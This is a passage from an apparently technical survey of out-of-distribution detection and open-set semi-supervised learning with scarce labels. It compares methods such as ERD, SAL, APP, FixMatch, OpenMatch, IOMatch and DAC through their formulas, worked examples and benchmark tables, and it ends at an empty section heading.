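The correction requires an estimate of $\pi$. It also estimates the last term from the labelled images, which a network can memorise. If the network becomes extremely confident that these images are ID, $\ell$ becomes enormous on them and the estimated penalty falls below zero, although the true penalty cannot be negative. Kiryo and colleagues' 2017 method, nnPU, keeps the estimate from going negative, but it adds no information about what other ID images look like.

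### Classifiers that disagree about the pool

Class labels can supply some of that information. UOOD puts two classifiers on top of one shared network and scores inputs by how much the classifiers disagree. Both learn the correct classes of the labelled images. On pool images, one is trained to spread its probability over all classes and the other to concentrate it on one. This moves their outputs further apart for a fox than for a dog, because the dog resembles labelled dogs, on which both classifiers have to agree.

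The resistance comes entirely from the labelled set. In *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution*, Sun and Wang (2022) point out that UOOD treats every pool image alike, so it needs many labels to tell which ones should resist. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with 250 labels on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet patches averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, but was 3% when they used known outliers to choose the final model.

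More labels per class did not always improve results. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, or four per class, UOOD reached an AUROC of 97% to 98% on three of the four outlier sets without using known outliers. This was probably possible because of the contrastive pretraining and because the outliers came from other datasets and were easy to recognise as a group.

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, create disagreement in a more direct way. Their method, ERD, starts from a classifier trained on the labelled set. It makes several copies and gives each one the whole pool with a single artificial label. One copy might learn that every pool image is a cat, and another that every one is a horse. Each copy continues to train on the labelled images as well, and training stops when accuracy on held-out ID images is highest.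 With $M$ copies, whose softmax outputs are $f_1,\dots,f_M$, the score is the negative of their average disagreement:

$$S_{\text{ERD}}(x)=-\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\lVert f_i(x)-f_j(x)\rVert_1.$$

Training must stop early. A dog in the pool carries a false label that conflicts with the labelled dogs, and networks tend to learn such labels late. A fox labelled "cat" conflicts less with the labelled data, so the network learns that label sooner. If training stops at the right time, all copies still classify the dog as a dog, but one classifies the fox as a cat and another classifies it as a horse. With longer training, their predictions for the dog differ too.

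Țifrea and colleagues tested this on near outliers by treating half of a dataset's classes as known and the rest as outliers. The table gives AUROC. The ordinary ensemble consists of five classifiers trained without the pool.

| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | ID against pool | nnPU | UOOD | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 92 | 81 | 96 | 91 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 85 | 61 | 69 | 89 |
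| CIFAR-100 | 78 | 66 | 53 | 70 | 81 |

These results are a serious test of the mixture argument, because labels were plentiful (40,000 when all of CIFAR-10 was known) and half of each pool were outliers. The plain classifier of ID images against the pool separated far outliers almost perfectly, but on near outliers it beat the ordinary ensemble only on CIFAR-10. nnPU did worse still on both CIFAR datasets, even though Țifrea and colleagues gave it the true outlier share. A network may not learn the ideal ranking when the differences are subtle, even though that ranking exists in theory.

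ERD was the most consistent method, with an average AUROC of 91% on a benchmark of medical images, compared with 85% for the best competitor. It is still far from reliable on near outliers. With the threshold set to catch 95% of them, it accepted only 57% of in-distribution images on CIFAR-10 and 41% on CIFAR-100. It also needs retraining whenever the pool changes, so it suits a weekly check of a hospital's X-rays better than immediate warnings.

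ERD is poorly suited to scarce labels. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a good stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters and few images in each cluster have a false label. For $K$ classes, the limit is a share of $1/(4(K-1))$, or 2.8% for ten classes. In their experiments, ERD still works when up to 11% of a cluster has a false label, with 4,000 labelled images of each CIFAR-10 class and about 500 in the pool.

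With 25 labelled dogs and about 4,975 in the pool, 99.5% of the dogs are falsely labelled as, say, cats or horses, so the copies will probably disagree about dogs as much as about foxes. To keep false labels in the minority, the pool could contain at most 24 dogs. At the same outlier share, the whole pool would contain about 240 ID images and 48 outliers, so ERD could use only a small fraction of the images available. Giving the labelled images more weight would restore the balance but would also encourage the network to memorise them. Choosing when to stop training requires further labelled images.

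### Filtering the pool before training

An older approach to positive-unlabelled learning first picks pool examples that are very likely to be outliers, trains a classifier on them and the known positives, and then repeats. Blanchard and colleagues describe such methods as heuristic and sensitive to the first choice of outliers. SAL takes a similar approach but does not repeat the steps, and it adds a guarantee.

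SAL averages the gradients of its first classifier's loss over the labelled images. For each pool image it computes the gradient $g_i$ as if the predicted class were correct, then subtracts the average $\bar g$. It finds the direction $v$ along which these differences are largest overall, and scores each image by

$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)^\top v\big)^2.$$

Images with a high $\tau_i$ become the candidate outliers for the second classifier. The gradient's direction matters a great deal to this score. When Du and colleagues used only the gradient's overall size instead, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 23.8%.

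Those results come from 25,000 labelled images and a pool with 10% outliers of the same type as in the test. Outlier Exposure, which used the same pool without filtering, had an average FPR95 of 18.9%. Du and colleagues also measured the filter itself, with photographs of textures as the outliers. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of ID images and missed 17% of outliers on CIFAR-10, and wrongly flagged 3.7% and missed 30% on CIFAR-100. At these rates, in a pool with 10% outliers, about 16% of the flagged images would be ID on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90% of the unfiltered pool.

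The guarantee limits both kinds of filtering error. In simplified form, the share of ID images wrongly flagged is at most

$$\frac{8\beta R^*}{T}+O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right)+O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\pi)m}}\right),$$

where $T$ is the filter's threshold, $R^*$ is the lowest loss that this type of classifier can reach on ID data, $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradient can change and $d$ is the number of parameters. The limit on missed outliers has a similar term, $\sqrt{d/n}$ divided by $\pi$. It also has a main term that vanishes only if the outliers change the pool's gradients enough.

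The theorem requires $n$ to be at least of the order of $d$. Even a single layer that turns 128 features into ten logits has 1,280 weights. For that layer, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.2 with 25,000 labels but 2.3 with 250, which makes the guarantee vacuous. The theorem also does not explain why SAL beat TSL on the shrunken pictures.

The gradient for the final-layer weights of class $k$ is $(p_k-1)\,\phi(x)$ if $k$ is the predicted class and $p_k\,\phi(x)$ otherwise, so a confident prediction gives a gradient near zero. In the example of the dog and the fox, the classifier trained on many labels multiplies the dog's features by −0.003 for the predicted class and the fox's by −0.494. With few labels, the factor is −0.335 for both, so only the direction of their features can separate them.

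The filter's threshold can also be set too low. Du and colleagues suggest a value that most labelled images, such as 95%, fall below. If the network has memorised those images, their gradients are almost zero, and so is the threshold. Most unlabelled ID images would then exceed it and enter the second stage as outliers. Setting the threshold on held-out labelled images would avoid this, but would leave even fewer for training.

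AIOL, Sun and Wang's method, selects likely ID images as well as likely outliers, and repeats the selection in every pass through the data. The network first learns from the labelled set and from a requirement to give two altered copies of a pool image similar predictions. It then goes through three steps:

1. It chooses the softmax temperature that best fits the correct classes of a labelled ID validation set.
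2. It computes the confidence of every pool image at that temperature and fits two bell curves to the results, one for likely ID images and one for likely outliers.
3. It selects images above the average confidence of the upper group as ID and images below the average of the lower group as outliers, and leaves out the rest.

Training then raises the network's confidence on the selected ID images, using its own predictions as pseudo-labels, and lowers its confidence on the selected outliers. AIOL also distorts and blends pool images so that the network trains on more varied images, which should help it detect outliers absent from the pool.

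Sun and Wang prove that, with two classes, a moderately higher temperature widens the gap between an ID image with high confidence and an outlier with lower confidence. For example, confidences of 99% and 90% become 91% and 75% at a temperature of 2, so the gap grows from 9 to 16 points. At a temperature of 10 it shrinks to 6. With two classes, the temperature never changes which image has the higher confidence. It can therefore make the two groups easier to tell apart only if ID images already tend to score higher, a condition that fails when labels are few.

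A two-component mixture model will divide any pool in two, whether or not the groups correspond to ID images and outliers. If a weak classifier is confident about dogs in common poses and unsure about other dogs, the low-confidence group will contain dogs in unusual poses, and training on this split will make the network even less sure of them. *IOMatch* reports that filtering out supposed outliers can do more harm than good when labels are extremely scarce.

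Sun and Wang report that AIOL beat the methods they compared it with. In the tests that mixed two datasets, outliers made up between about a sixth and a half of the images in the pool. Sun and Wang had 100 labels per class plus the validation set, while Zhou and colleagues had 25 labels per class on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100. Having more labels makes it much easier to start with a method that depends on confidence.

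### A few labelled requests and a mixed pool

The same problem arises with requests to chatbots. A company can label a few examples of each intent that its chatbot supports, and its logs supply thousands of unlabelled requests, many of them outside those intents. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *APP*, tested this case with five, ten and 20 labels per known intent. They used Banking, which has 77 intents, and StackOverflow, a set of programming questions with 20 intents. In the main tests, a quarter of the intents were known. With ten labels per known intent, Banking had 190 labelled requests and an unlabelled pool of 8,813, while StackOverflow had 50 labelled questions and a pool of 11,950. Outliers made up about three quarters of each pool, far more than in the image experiments.

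APP first fine-tunes BERT, a pretrained language model, on the labelled requests. Training brings the representations of requests with the same intent closer together and learns a central point, or prototype, for each intent. Each request's score is its cosine similarity to the nearest prototype. This first stage, which Wang and colleagues call ProtoOOD, does not use the unlabelled pool.

The second stage pseudo-labels only a few requests at first, because it sets its thresholds at the fifth-highest and fifth-lowest scores in the pool. Training then pulls requests pseudo-labelled as ID towards the prototypes and pushes those pseudo-labelled as outliers away, so more requests pass the thresholds in later rounds.

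Wang and colleagues emphasise the F1 score for outliers, which combines the share of outliers caught with the share of rejections that are correct. Three quarters of the test requests are outliers, so a detector that rejects everything would have an F1 of about 86%, higher than APP's 84.2% on StackOverflow with ten labels. The table therefore lists the share of known requests assigned the right intent separately from the share of outliers rejected.

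| Dataset, labels per intent | Known, energy | Known, ProtoOOD | Known, APP | Outliers, energy | Outliers, ProtoOOD | Outliers, APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 5 | 53.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| Banking, 10 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| Banking, 20 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 89.1 |
| StackOverflow, 5 | 44.1 | 53.5 | 51.5 | 35.5 | 37.8 | 60.6 |
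| StackOverflow, 10 | 57.5 | 63.2 | 61.7 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 79.7 |
| StackOverflow, 20 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 91.7 |

Prototypes helped most when labels were scarcest. With 20 labels per intent, they were little or no better than the energy score at recognising known requests. The unlabelled pool made a larger difference on StackOverflow, where it raised the share of outliers rejected by 23 to 35 points but lowered accuracy on known requests by about two points. On Banking, it improved both figures, but by smaller amounts.

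The accuracy on known requests looks low partly because the threshold accepts only 75% of the known requests in a validation set. A chatbot set up this way turns away about a quarter of the requests it should handle. In the ten-label tests, the validation set contained another ten labelled requests per intent, so the method used 20 labelled requests per intent in total.

Plain pseudo-labelling can be worse than ignoring the unlabelled pool. With five labels per intent on Banking, training only on the supposed ID requests lowered the share of outliers rejected from 73.3% to 62.6%. With ten labels, the share was 68.9% with only the pull added, 71.5% with only the push, and 87.0% with both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two must balance each other because pushing alone also drives away ID requests with wrong pseudo-labels.

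The published formula applies the push only when the cosine similarity exceeds 1.1, but a cosine is never above 1. The push clearly affected the results, so the code must differ from the formula and probably measures similarity on another scale.

Wang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to name the intent of each request or answer "unknown". On what appears to be the Banking test with a quarter of the intents known, and with five examples per intent, ChatGPT assigned the right intent to 89.8% of known requests, compared with 64.0% for APP, but rejected only 29.6% of outliers, compared with 76.0%. Their table labels the test as Banking with half the intents known, but the averages in the ChatGPT rows are consistent only with about 19 known intents covering a quarter of the requests. The table also places APP's StackOverflow result beside ChatGPT's, so the APP figures given here are instead those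 for Banking with a quarter of the intents known.

ChatGPT rejected 42.7% of outliers when given no examples, and accepted more of them as examples were added. It had no threshold to adjust and did not use the unlabelled pool, so the comparison partly reflects how readily each system labels an input "unknown". The comparison also used a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger language models available now.

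## Rejecting outliers while training a semi-supervised classifier

Semi-supervised learning uses the pool mainly to improve the classifier, so the main concern with outliers in the pool is that they can harm training. A method can try to discard them, but with few labels it also discards many in-distribution (ID) images that the classifier needs.

### How FixMatch uses unlabelled images

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, introduced the algorithm that most of these methods extend. They designed it for pools without outliers. In each training step, the network processes 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images:

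1. It learns the labelled images in the usual way.
2. It predicts class probabilities for a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image, which is at most flipped and shifted by up to 12.5%.
3. If the largest probability is at least 95%, the predicted class becomes the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise the image plays no part in this step.
4. It learns to predict the same pseudo-label for a strongly altered copy, which has heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch.

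Let $a(u)$ be the weak copy of an unlabelled image $u$, $A(u)$ the strong copy and $\hat y$ the pseudo-label. The loss on a batch of $m$ unlabelled images is

$$L_u=\frac1m\sum_{u}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k p_k(a(u))\ge 0.95\Big]\cdot\big(-\log p_{\hat y}(A(u))\big).$$

A network that already recognises the weak copy of a dog has little to learn from it, but it can learn from the strong copy, which it may still get wrong because of the distortion. Few predictions reach the 95% cutoff at first, so training starts with easy images.

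With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy, while plain pseudo-labelling reached 50.2%. With four labels per class, FixMatch still reached 88.6%.

### How an outlier reinforces its own error

Suppose the pool contains a fox, and the network gives the class "dog" a probability of 96% for the weak copy and 60% for the strong one. The fox passes the cutoff with the pseudo-label "dog". The gradient of the loss with respect to the dog logit is $0.60-1=-0.40$, so the training step raises that logit. Next time the network will probably give "dog" a higher probability for this fox, and similar foxes will start to pass the cutoff too.

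The same thing can happen to a dog that the network mistakes for a cat, but the labelled dogs counteract that error. *OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) points out that outliers have no labelled examples near them. The labelled set does nothing to separate the fox from the dogs, and every pseudo-label the fox could receive is wrong.

The timing of pseudo-labels in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* fits this account. For several groups of species, most correct pseudo-labels appeared early in training, while those that placed outliers in overly specific groups appeared later, in a separate wave.

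### Filtering the pool with a detector

An obvious response is to find the outliers and leave them out. *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Yu, Ikami and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called MTCF. It gives every labelled image an outlier score of 0 and every pool image a score of 1, then trains a network to predict these scores. Many of the initial scores are wrong because the pool also contains ID images, so after each pass through the data, MTCF replaces the pool images' scores with the network's predictions. This relies on the network learning general differences before it memorises individual wrong scores, and a high learning rate encourages it to learn in that order.

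The classifier then trains on the labelled images and the pool images with low scores. MTCF sets the cutoff by Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups, each as uniform as possible. Yu and colleagues used at least 250 labels. Their outliers were scaled-down photographs from other datasets or random noise, which are much easier to separate from the labelled images than foxes are from dogs.

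OpenMatch, Saito and colleagues' method, has a detector that also uses the class labels. For each known class $k$, a separate classifier estimates the probability $o_k(x)$ that $x$ belongs to that class rather than to anything else. The loss on an image with label $y$ is

$$-\log o_y(x)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}o_k(x)\Big).$$

Training on a labelled image of a dog raises the dog classifier's output and lowers the highest output among the other classes. Images of the other known classes serve as negative examples for the dog classifier, so the detector needs no known outliers. An ordinary classifier first predicts the most likely class $\hat y$ for an image $x$, and OpenMatch rejects the image if that class's detector output, $o_{\hat y}(x)$, is below 0.5.

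Two further losses use the whole pool. One keeps the detector's outputs similar for two crops of the same image, without turning them into definite labels. The other, entropy minimisation, pushes each output towards 0 or 1. After ten passes through the data, OpenMatch starts applying FixMatch to the images its detector accepts. With 300 labels on CIFAR-10, OpenMatch had a classification error of 10.4%, about half the previous best of 20.3%.

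### Over-rejection

The filter works much worse when labels are scarcer. In *Diversify and Conquer*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025) trace this to the assumption behind most such detectors that training on the labelled images will make the model confident about other ID images, but not about outliers. Five labelled dogs cannot represent all the breeds, poses and backgrounds in the pool, so most of the other dogs look unfamiliar too, and the detector rejects them along with the foxes.

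This error also reinforces itself, because the classifier never trains on the rejected dogs. OpenMatch's entropy loss may worsen it. If the dog classifier gives an unusual dog an output of 0.4, the loss pushes that output towards 0.

*IOMatch* measures the harm on CIFAR-10, with the six animal classes as known classes and the four vehicle classes as outliers. With four labels per class, FixMatch, which ignores the problem of outliers, reached a closed-set accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 49.2% for MTCF and 43.6% for OpenMatch. With 25 labels per class, FixMatch was still 19 points ahead of MTCF and 27 ahead of OpenMatch.

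### Keeping the doubtful images

IOMatch keeps one detector per class but uses its output to write a softer label. Let $p_k$ be the ordinary classifier's probability for class $k$. IOMatch estimates the probability that an image really belongs to class $k$, and the probability that it is an outlier, as

$$q_k=p_k\,o_k,\qquad q_{K+1}=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,o_k.$$

It then trains a further classifier with $K+1$ outputs on these values, using every pool image whose largest $q$ is above 0.5.

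Suppose the classifier gives the unusual dog probabilities of 15% for cat, 80% for dog and 5% for horse, and the detector outputs for the same classes are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10. OpenMatch rejects the image because the dog detector's output of 0.45 is below 0.5. IOMatch gives the image a target of 57.5% outlier, 36% dog, 6% cat and 0.5% horse. This target wrongly ranks outlier as the most likely answer, but the network still learns from it that the image has a lot in common with dogs.

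The ordinary classifier uses a stricter filter, training only on images whose outlier probability is below 50% and whose class probability is above 95%. The dog image fails both tests for now, but it still helps train the shared part of the network, so the classifier may accept it later.

Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023) went further in *SSB* and trained the classifier on every confidently pseudo-labelled image, including outliers. They argue that a fox pseudo-labelled "dog" can act as an altered picture of a dog and make the class more varied.

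This conflicts with the detector's task of separating foxes from dogs. SSB therefore gives the classifier and the detector separate small networks between the shared features and the final outputs. Its detector has one classifier per class, as in OpenMatch, and also learns from the pool. If an image's output for "horse" is very low, SSB uses the image as an example of a non-horse. These labels are much more reliable than ordinary pseudo-labels, because ruling out one class is easier than finding the right one.

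### DAC: ten heads that disagree

Kong and colleagues looked for a signal that depends less on the labelled set. They trained several FixMatch models from the same starting point and with the same labels, but gave each a different set of 20,000 pool images, half of them outliers. The models mostly agreed about ID images but often disagreed about outliers. For example, if dogs are a labelled class and foxes are outliers, every model learns to recognise dogs from the same labelled images, but how it classifies foxes depends on which foxes were in its set of pool images.

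Kong and colleagues' method, DAC, detects outliers by disagreement among ten small classifiers, or heads, that share one encoder. Each head trains with the FixMatch loss. A second loss lowers the mutual information between every pair of heads, so that one head's predictions reveal less about the other's. ERD, the method of Țifrea and colleagues, also detects outliers by disagreement, but it needs several full models and gives the unlabelled pool false labels.

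For head $i$, let $p^{(i)}(x)$ be its class probabilities. The consensus score is an average over pairs of heads:

$$\hat s(x)=\text{mean}_{i,j}\;\exp\!\big(-\lVert p^{(i)}(x)-p^{(j)}(x)\rVert_1\big).$$

If two heads give a dog the probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) for cat, dog and horse, the distance between them is 0.1 and the pair contributes 0.90. If they give a fox the probabilities (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), the distance is 1.4 and the pair contributes 0.25.

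DAC rescales the scores so that the lowest in the pool is 0 and the highest is 1, and smooths them over successive training steps. Otsu's method then sets a threshold $t$. Instead of discarding images below it, DAC reduces their weight in the FixMatch loss of the main classifier:

$$\omega(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x)\ge t,\\ \big(s(x)/t\big)^{1.5} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, an image with a score of 0.5 keeps 76% of its weight, one with 0.3 keeps 35% and one with 0.1 keeps 7%. Otsu's method, like AIOL's two bell curves, would split even a pool without outliers. But because the weights are soft, an ID image just below the threshold loses only a little influence.

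The losses that train the heads do not change the encoder, because pushing the heads apart could damage the features that the main classifier needs. So that the encoder still learns from the consensus, DAC forms a target with $K+1$ classes, as IOMatch does, by multiplying the main classifier's probabilities by $s(x)$ and assigning $1-s(x)$ to "outlier". It then trains the encoder so that images with similar features have similar targets. This moves images on which the heads disagree away from the known classes.

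Kong and colleagues added these parts to FixMatch one by one. The table shows accuracy when each of 50 known CIFAR-100 classes has ten labelled images and the other 50 classes are outliers.

| Version | Closed-set accuracy | Balanced open-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 59.8 | – |
| + ten heads | 60.4 | 41.5 |
| + mutual information loss | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| + training the encoder on the consensus | 64.2 | 61.8 |
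| + soft weights (full DAC) | 65.4 | 63.3 |

Using ten heads alone helps little because they end up too similar. Forcing them to differ added 13 points of open-set accuracy but less than one point of closed-set accuracy. The classifier improved mainly when the consensus among the heads also influenced the features.

The mutual information loss also penalises the two heads for agreeing correctly on ID images. If both heads classified 50 equally common classes perfectly, each head's output could be predicted perfectly from the other's, and the loss would be at its highest. Only the labels and pseudo-labels keep the heads in agreement. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can make the heads diverge too much, particularly when there are few classes.

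### The comparison with five labels per class

Kong and colleagues ran all the methods with the same network, data splits and random seeds. The table gives their results with five labels per class. FixMatch has no detector, so it has no open-set result.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 6 known: closed | CIFAR-10, 6 known: open | CIFAR-100, 50 known: closed | CIFAR-100, 50 known: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
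| FixMatch | 85.6 | – | 50.4 | – |
| MTCF | 42.3 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 19.4 |
| OpenMatch | 47.3 | 14.1 | 52.4 | 17.3 |
| SSB | 76.3 | 65.3 | 42.4 | 41.5 |
| IOMatch | 90.1 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 50.4 |
| DAC | 89.7 | 70.1 | 57.0 | 53.4 |

OpenMatch's balanced open-set accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 14.3% (1/7), which a model would get by giving every input the same answer. Its ordinary classifier labelled 47% of ID images correctly, so the detector most likely rejected almost every input.

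Over-rejection explains SSB's result less well. SSB's classifier trains on every confident pseudo-label, as FixMatch's does, so the detector cannot have discarded useful images. Yet SSB was eight points less accurate than FixMatch on CIFAR-100. The detector may instead have harmed the shared features, since the separate small networks only reduce the conflict between the two tasks.

DAC's half-point lead over IOMatch in closed-set accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead in open-set accuracy was three points, and grew to about seven with ten labels per class and five with 25. Kong and colleagues tuned DAC on CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes, which probably helped it there. They suspect the settings they chose also explain why it lost to IOMatch on CIFAR-10.

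They also reported each method's best closed-set result over all training epochs. This overstates how well every method would perform in practice, especially the unstable ones, because someone with 250 labels and no large test set could not identify the best epoch.

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* and found a partly different ranking. They used the same class splits and selected the best epoch on validation data. They included UAGreg, an earlier method that smooths its outlier scores across similar images and uses them as soft weights. The table shows both sets of results for 50 known CIFAR-100 classes with five labels each.

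| Method | Closed, Kong and colleagues | Closed, Chen and colleagues | Open, Kong and colleagues | Open, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 50.4 | 52.3 | – | – |
| OpenMatch | 52.4 | 44.6 | 17.3 | – |
| UAGreg | 55.3 | 60.7 | 45.7 | – |
| IOMatch | 56.5 | 59.5 | 50.4 | 48.7 |
| DAC | 57.0 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 54.7 |

In the rerun, DAC classified known images less accurately than IOMatch and UAGreg, but its open-set lead over IOMatch grew to six points. On CIFAR-10, IOMatch's open-set lead shrank from 4.7 points to half a point. There is therefore fairly good evidence that DAC is better at combining classification and rejection when there are many classes, but weak evidence that it is the best classifier.

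Disagreement between heads should fail to reveal an outlier when every head makes the same mistake, which might happen if the outlier resembles a known class, as a fox resembles a dog. Kong and colleagues tested a version of this case on CIFAR-100, with 60 known classes, ten labels per class, and outliers from the same broad groups as the known classes. They still reported a balanced open-set accuracy of 65.7% for DAC, compared with 57.0% for IOMatch.

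Their most realistic test used Semi-iNat, a collection of wildlife photographs with 810 known classes, about 12 labels per class and 313,248 unlabelled images. The known classes are imbalanced, and the unlabelled images include many unknown classes. Trained from scratch, DAC classified 17.7% of images correctly, FixMatch 13.9% and OpenMatch 12.2%, while training without the unlabelled images gave 12.1%. When the networks first learned features from unlabelled images, DAC reached 22.9%. SimMatch, which compares images with each other and does not handle outliers, was next at 22.2%, so outlier handling added less when the features were better.

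### Calibrating the classifier and the detector

How well the 95% cutoff works depends on how accurate the confidence scores are. *CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) therefore calibrates both the classifier and the detector during training, so that their confidence matches their accuracy. Calibrating after training would be too late, because the classifier would already have learned from the wrong pseudo-labels.

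CaliMatch sorts labelled validation images into groups by confidence and measures the accuracy in each group. If the network is right for only 80% of the images in its most confident group, an image labelled "dog" in that group gets a target of 80% dog, with the remaining 20% spread evenly over the other classes. CaliMatch learns two temperatures along with the network, one for the classifier and one for the detector, which help the network match these softer targets. It trains on a pool image if $\sum_k p_k o_k$, computed with calibrated probabilities, is above 0.5 and the largest class probability is above 95%.

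Bae and colleagues show mathematically that less overconfidence can bring the FixMatch gradient closer to what it would be without outliers or wrong pseudo-labels. But the validation images are all ID, and a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on cats, dogs and horses can still be 98% sure that a fox is a dog.

Scarce labels also make the validation set less reliable. If a group contains 20 images and the true accuracy is 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. CaliMatch could then easily correct for nonexistent overconfidence or miss real overconfidence.

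### Correcting the gradient instead of the selection

Chen and colleagues leave the choice of images to existing methods and change how those images affect training. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on the labelled images and $g_u$ the gradient of the loss on the pool. If the two conflict, meaning that $g_u^\top g_s<0$, they remove the part of $g_u$ that works against the labels:

$$\tilde g_u=g_u-\frac{g_u^\top g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s.$$

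For example, with $g_s=(2,0)$ and $g_u=(-1,3)$, the corrected gradient is $(0,3)$. The correction removes only the part of the pool's gradient that opposes the gradient from the labelled images. When the two gradients do not conflict, $g_u$ stays as it is.

Chen and colleagues arrived at this by comparing the gradients from different kinds of pool images with the gradient that correct labels would give. Outliers mostly produced gradients at right angles to the correct one, which add noise but don't directly undo what the network has learned. Difficult ID images with wrong pseudo-labels often produced gradients that pointed the opposite way. A dog in an unusual pose shares features with the labelled dogs, so teaching the network that it is an outlier weakens the features that identify dogs.

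If this is right, over-rejection does more direct damage than the outliers themselves, at least for methods that train on rejected images as an extra class. But perpendicular gradients are only weak evidence that outliers are harmless, because two unrelated gradients in a network with a million parameters are almost always nearly perpendicular. The small effects of thousands of similar fox images could still add up and shift the features in a harmful direction.

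The correction improved results in most settings, usually by less than two points. With five labels per class on CIFAR-10, it raised IOMatch's closed-set accuracy from 89.9% to 91.9%. OpenMatch barely changed, staying at about 47%, presumably because a corrected gradient cannot recover images the filter has already discarded. For DAC with 50 known CIFAR-100 classes, closed-set accuracy rose by 0.3 points and open-set accuracy fell by 0.9. Many of these changes are within the variation between runs.

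The labelled gradient $g_s$ may also be a poor guide when it comes from 30 images, because it is small and mostly noise once the network has fitted them. Chen and colleagues therefore tried comparing $g_u$ with several recent labelled gradients, and got steadier results when they used a moderate number of them.

### Imbalanced pools

The known classes in the CIFAR tests are all equally common, which is unrealistic for a skin clinic. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (Yuan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labelled set balanced but uses an unlabelled pool that contains known classes of unequal size as well as unknown classes. The common classes then take up most of the feature space and squeeze the rare ones together.

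Their method spreads the class centres evenly around a common midpoint, the hub, and pulls each image towards the centre of its class. A second classifier estimates how much evidence $e_k\ge 0$ an image provides for each of the $K$ known classes, and its uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{K}{K+\sum_k e_k}.$$

With ten classes, an image with no evidence for any of them has an uncertainty of 1, and one with total evidence of 90 has an uncertainty of 0.1. In every batch, the method treats the most uncertain 10% of images as likely outliers, pulls them towards the hub and keeps them out of pseudo-labelling. Because this share is fixed, the method would set aside the hardest ID images even in a pool without outliers.

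The table gives classification accuracy with ten labels per class. FreeMatch is a version of FixMatch that adjusts its confidence cutoffs during training and does not account for possible outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeMatch | 64.5 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
| IOMatch | 67.3 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| CaliMatch | 51.3 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 71.6 | 19.8 | 27.5 |

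On the two datasets with about 100 known classes, IOMatch and CaliMatch did far worse than FreeMatch, and the new method only matched it. On CIFAR-100, the best earlier method was plain FixMatch, which scored 3.3 points below the new method. IOMatch's success on balanced pools evidently does not carry over to all imbalanced ones.

Yuan and colleagues also measured what each part of their method adds. With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, pulling images towards their class centres raised accuracy by 10.5 points, while identifying and moving likely outliers added 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, handling outliers added only about half a point on average. Most of the benefit in these tests came from addressing unequal classes and weak features.

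### Giving outliers a correct label

FixMatch mislabels the fox because none of the available pseudo-labels is correct. A class hierarchy can solve this problem by providing broader labels such as "canine", which is correct for a fox even if the classifier has no fox class. SemiHOC, the method in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, uses this idea to place outliers in the right broad group.

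Suppose SemiHOC gives an image a 50% probability of belonging to one of the known dog breeds, 47% of being some other canine and 3% of being anything else. None of these reaches the 95% cutoff, but the two canine probabilities add up to 97%. SemiHOC therefore labels the image "canine" without choosing a more specific class. Separate classifiers handle each level of the hierarchy, and only those down to the "canine" level train on the image.

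SemiHOC also uses the late wave of wrong pseudo-labels as a warning. For each group, it tracks how many images receive its label for the first time in each epoch. Once this number has peaked and dropped sharply, SemiHOC accepts no new images for the group.

The tests used fixed DINOv2 features and measured the average number of steps in the hierarchy between the predicted group and the true one, giving ID images and outliers equal weight. With 20 labels per class on iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, SemiHOC was off by 0.69 steps. Without the pool, a model trained on all the ID labels was off by 0.71 steps, and one trained on the same 20 labels per class was off by 0.76.

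SemiHOC did not match full supervision on every dataset. On a collection of bird photographs, it was off by 0.84 steps with 20 labels per class, compared with 0.75 for full supervision. On ImageNet classes, it was still slightly behind with 50 labels per class, at 1.12 against 1.05. The test used the same outlier classes as SemiHOC's training pool, and the fully supervised model never saw that pool, so SemiHOC's advantage may be smaller on unseen outliers. Many problems also have no hierarchy that reflects how things look.

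### Are rejection and classification the same goal?

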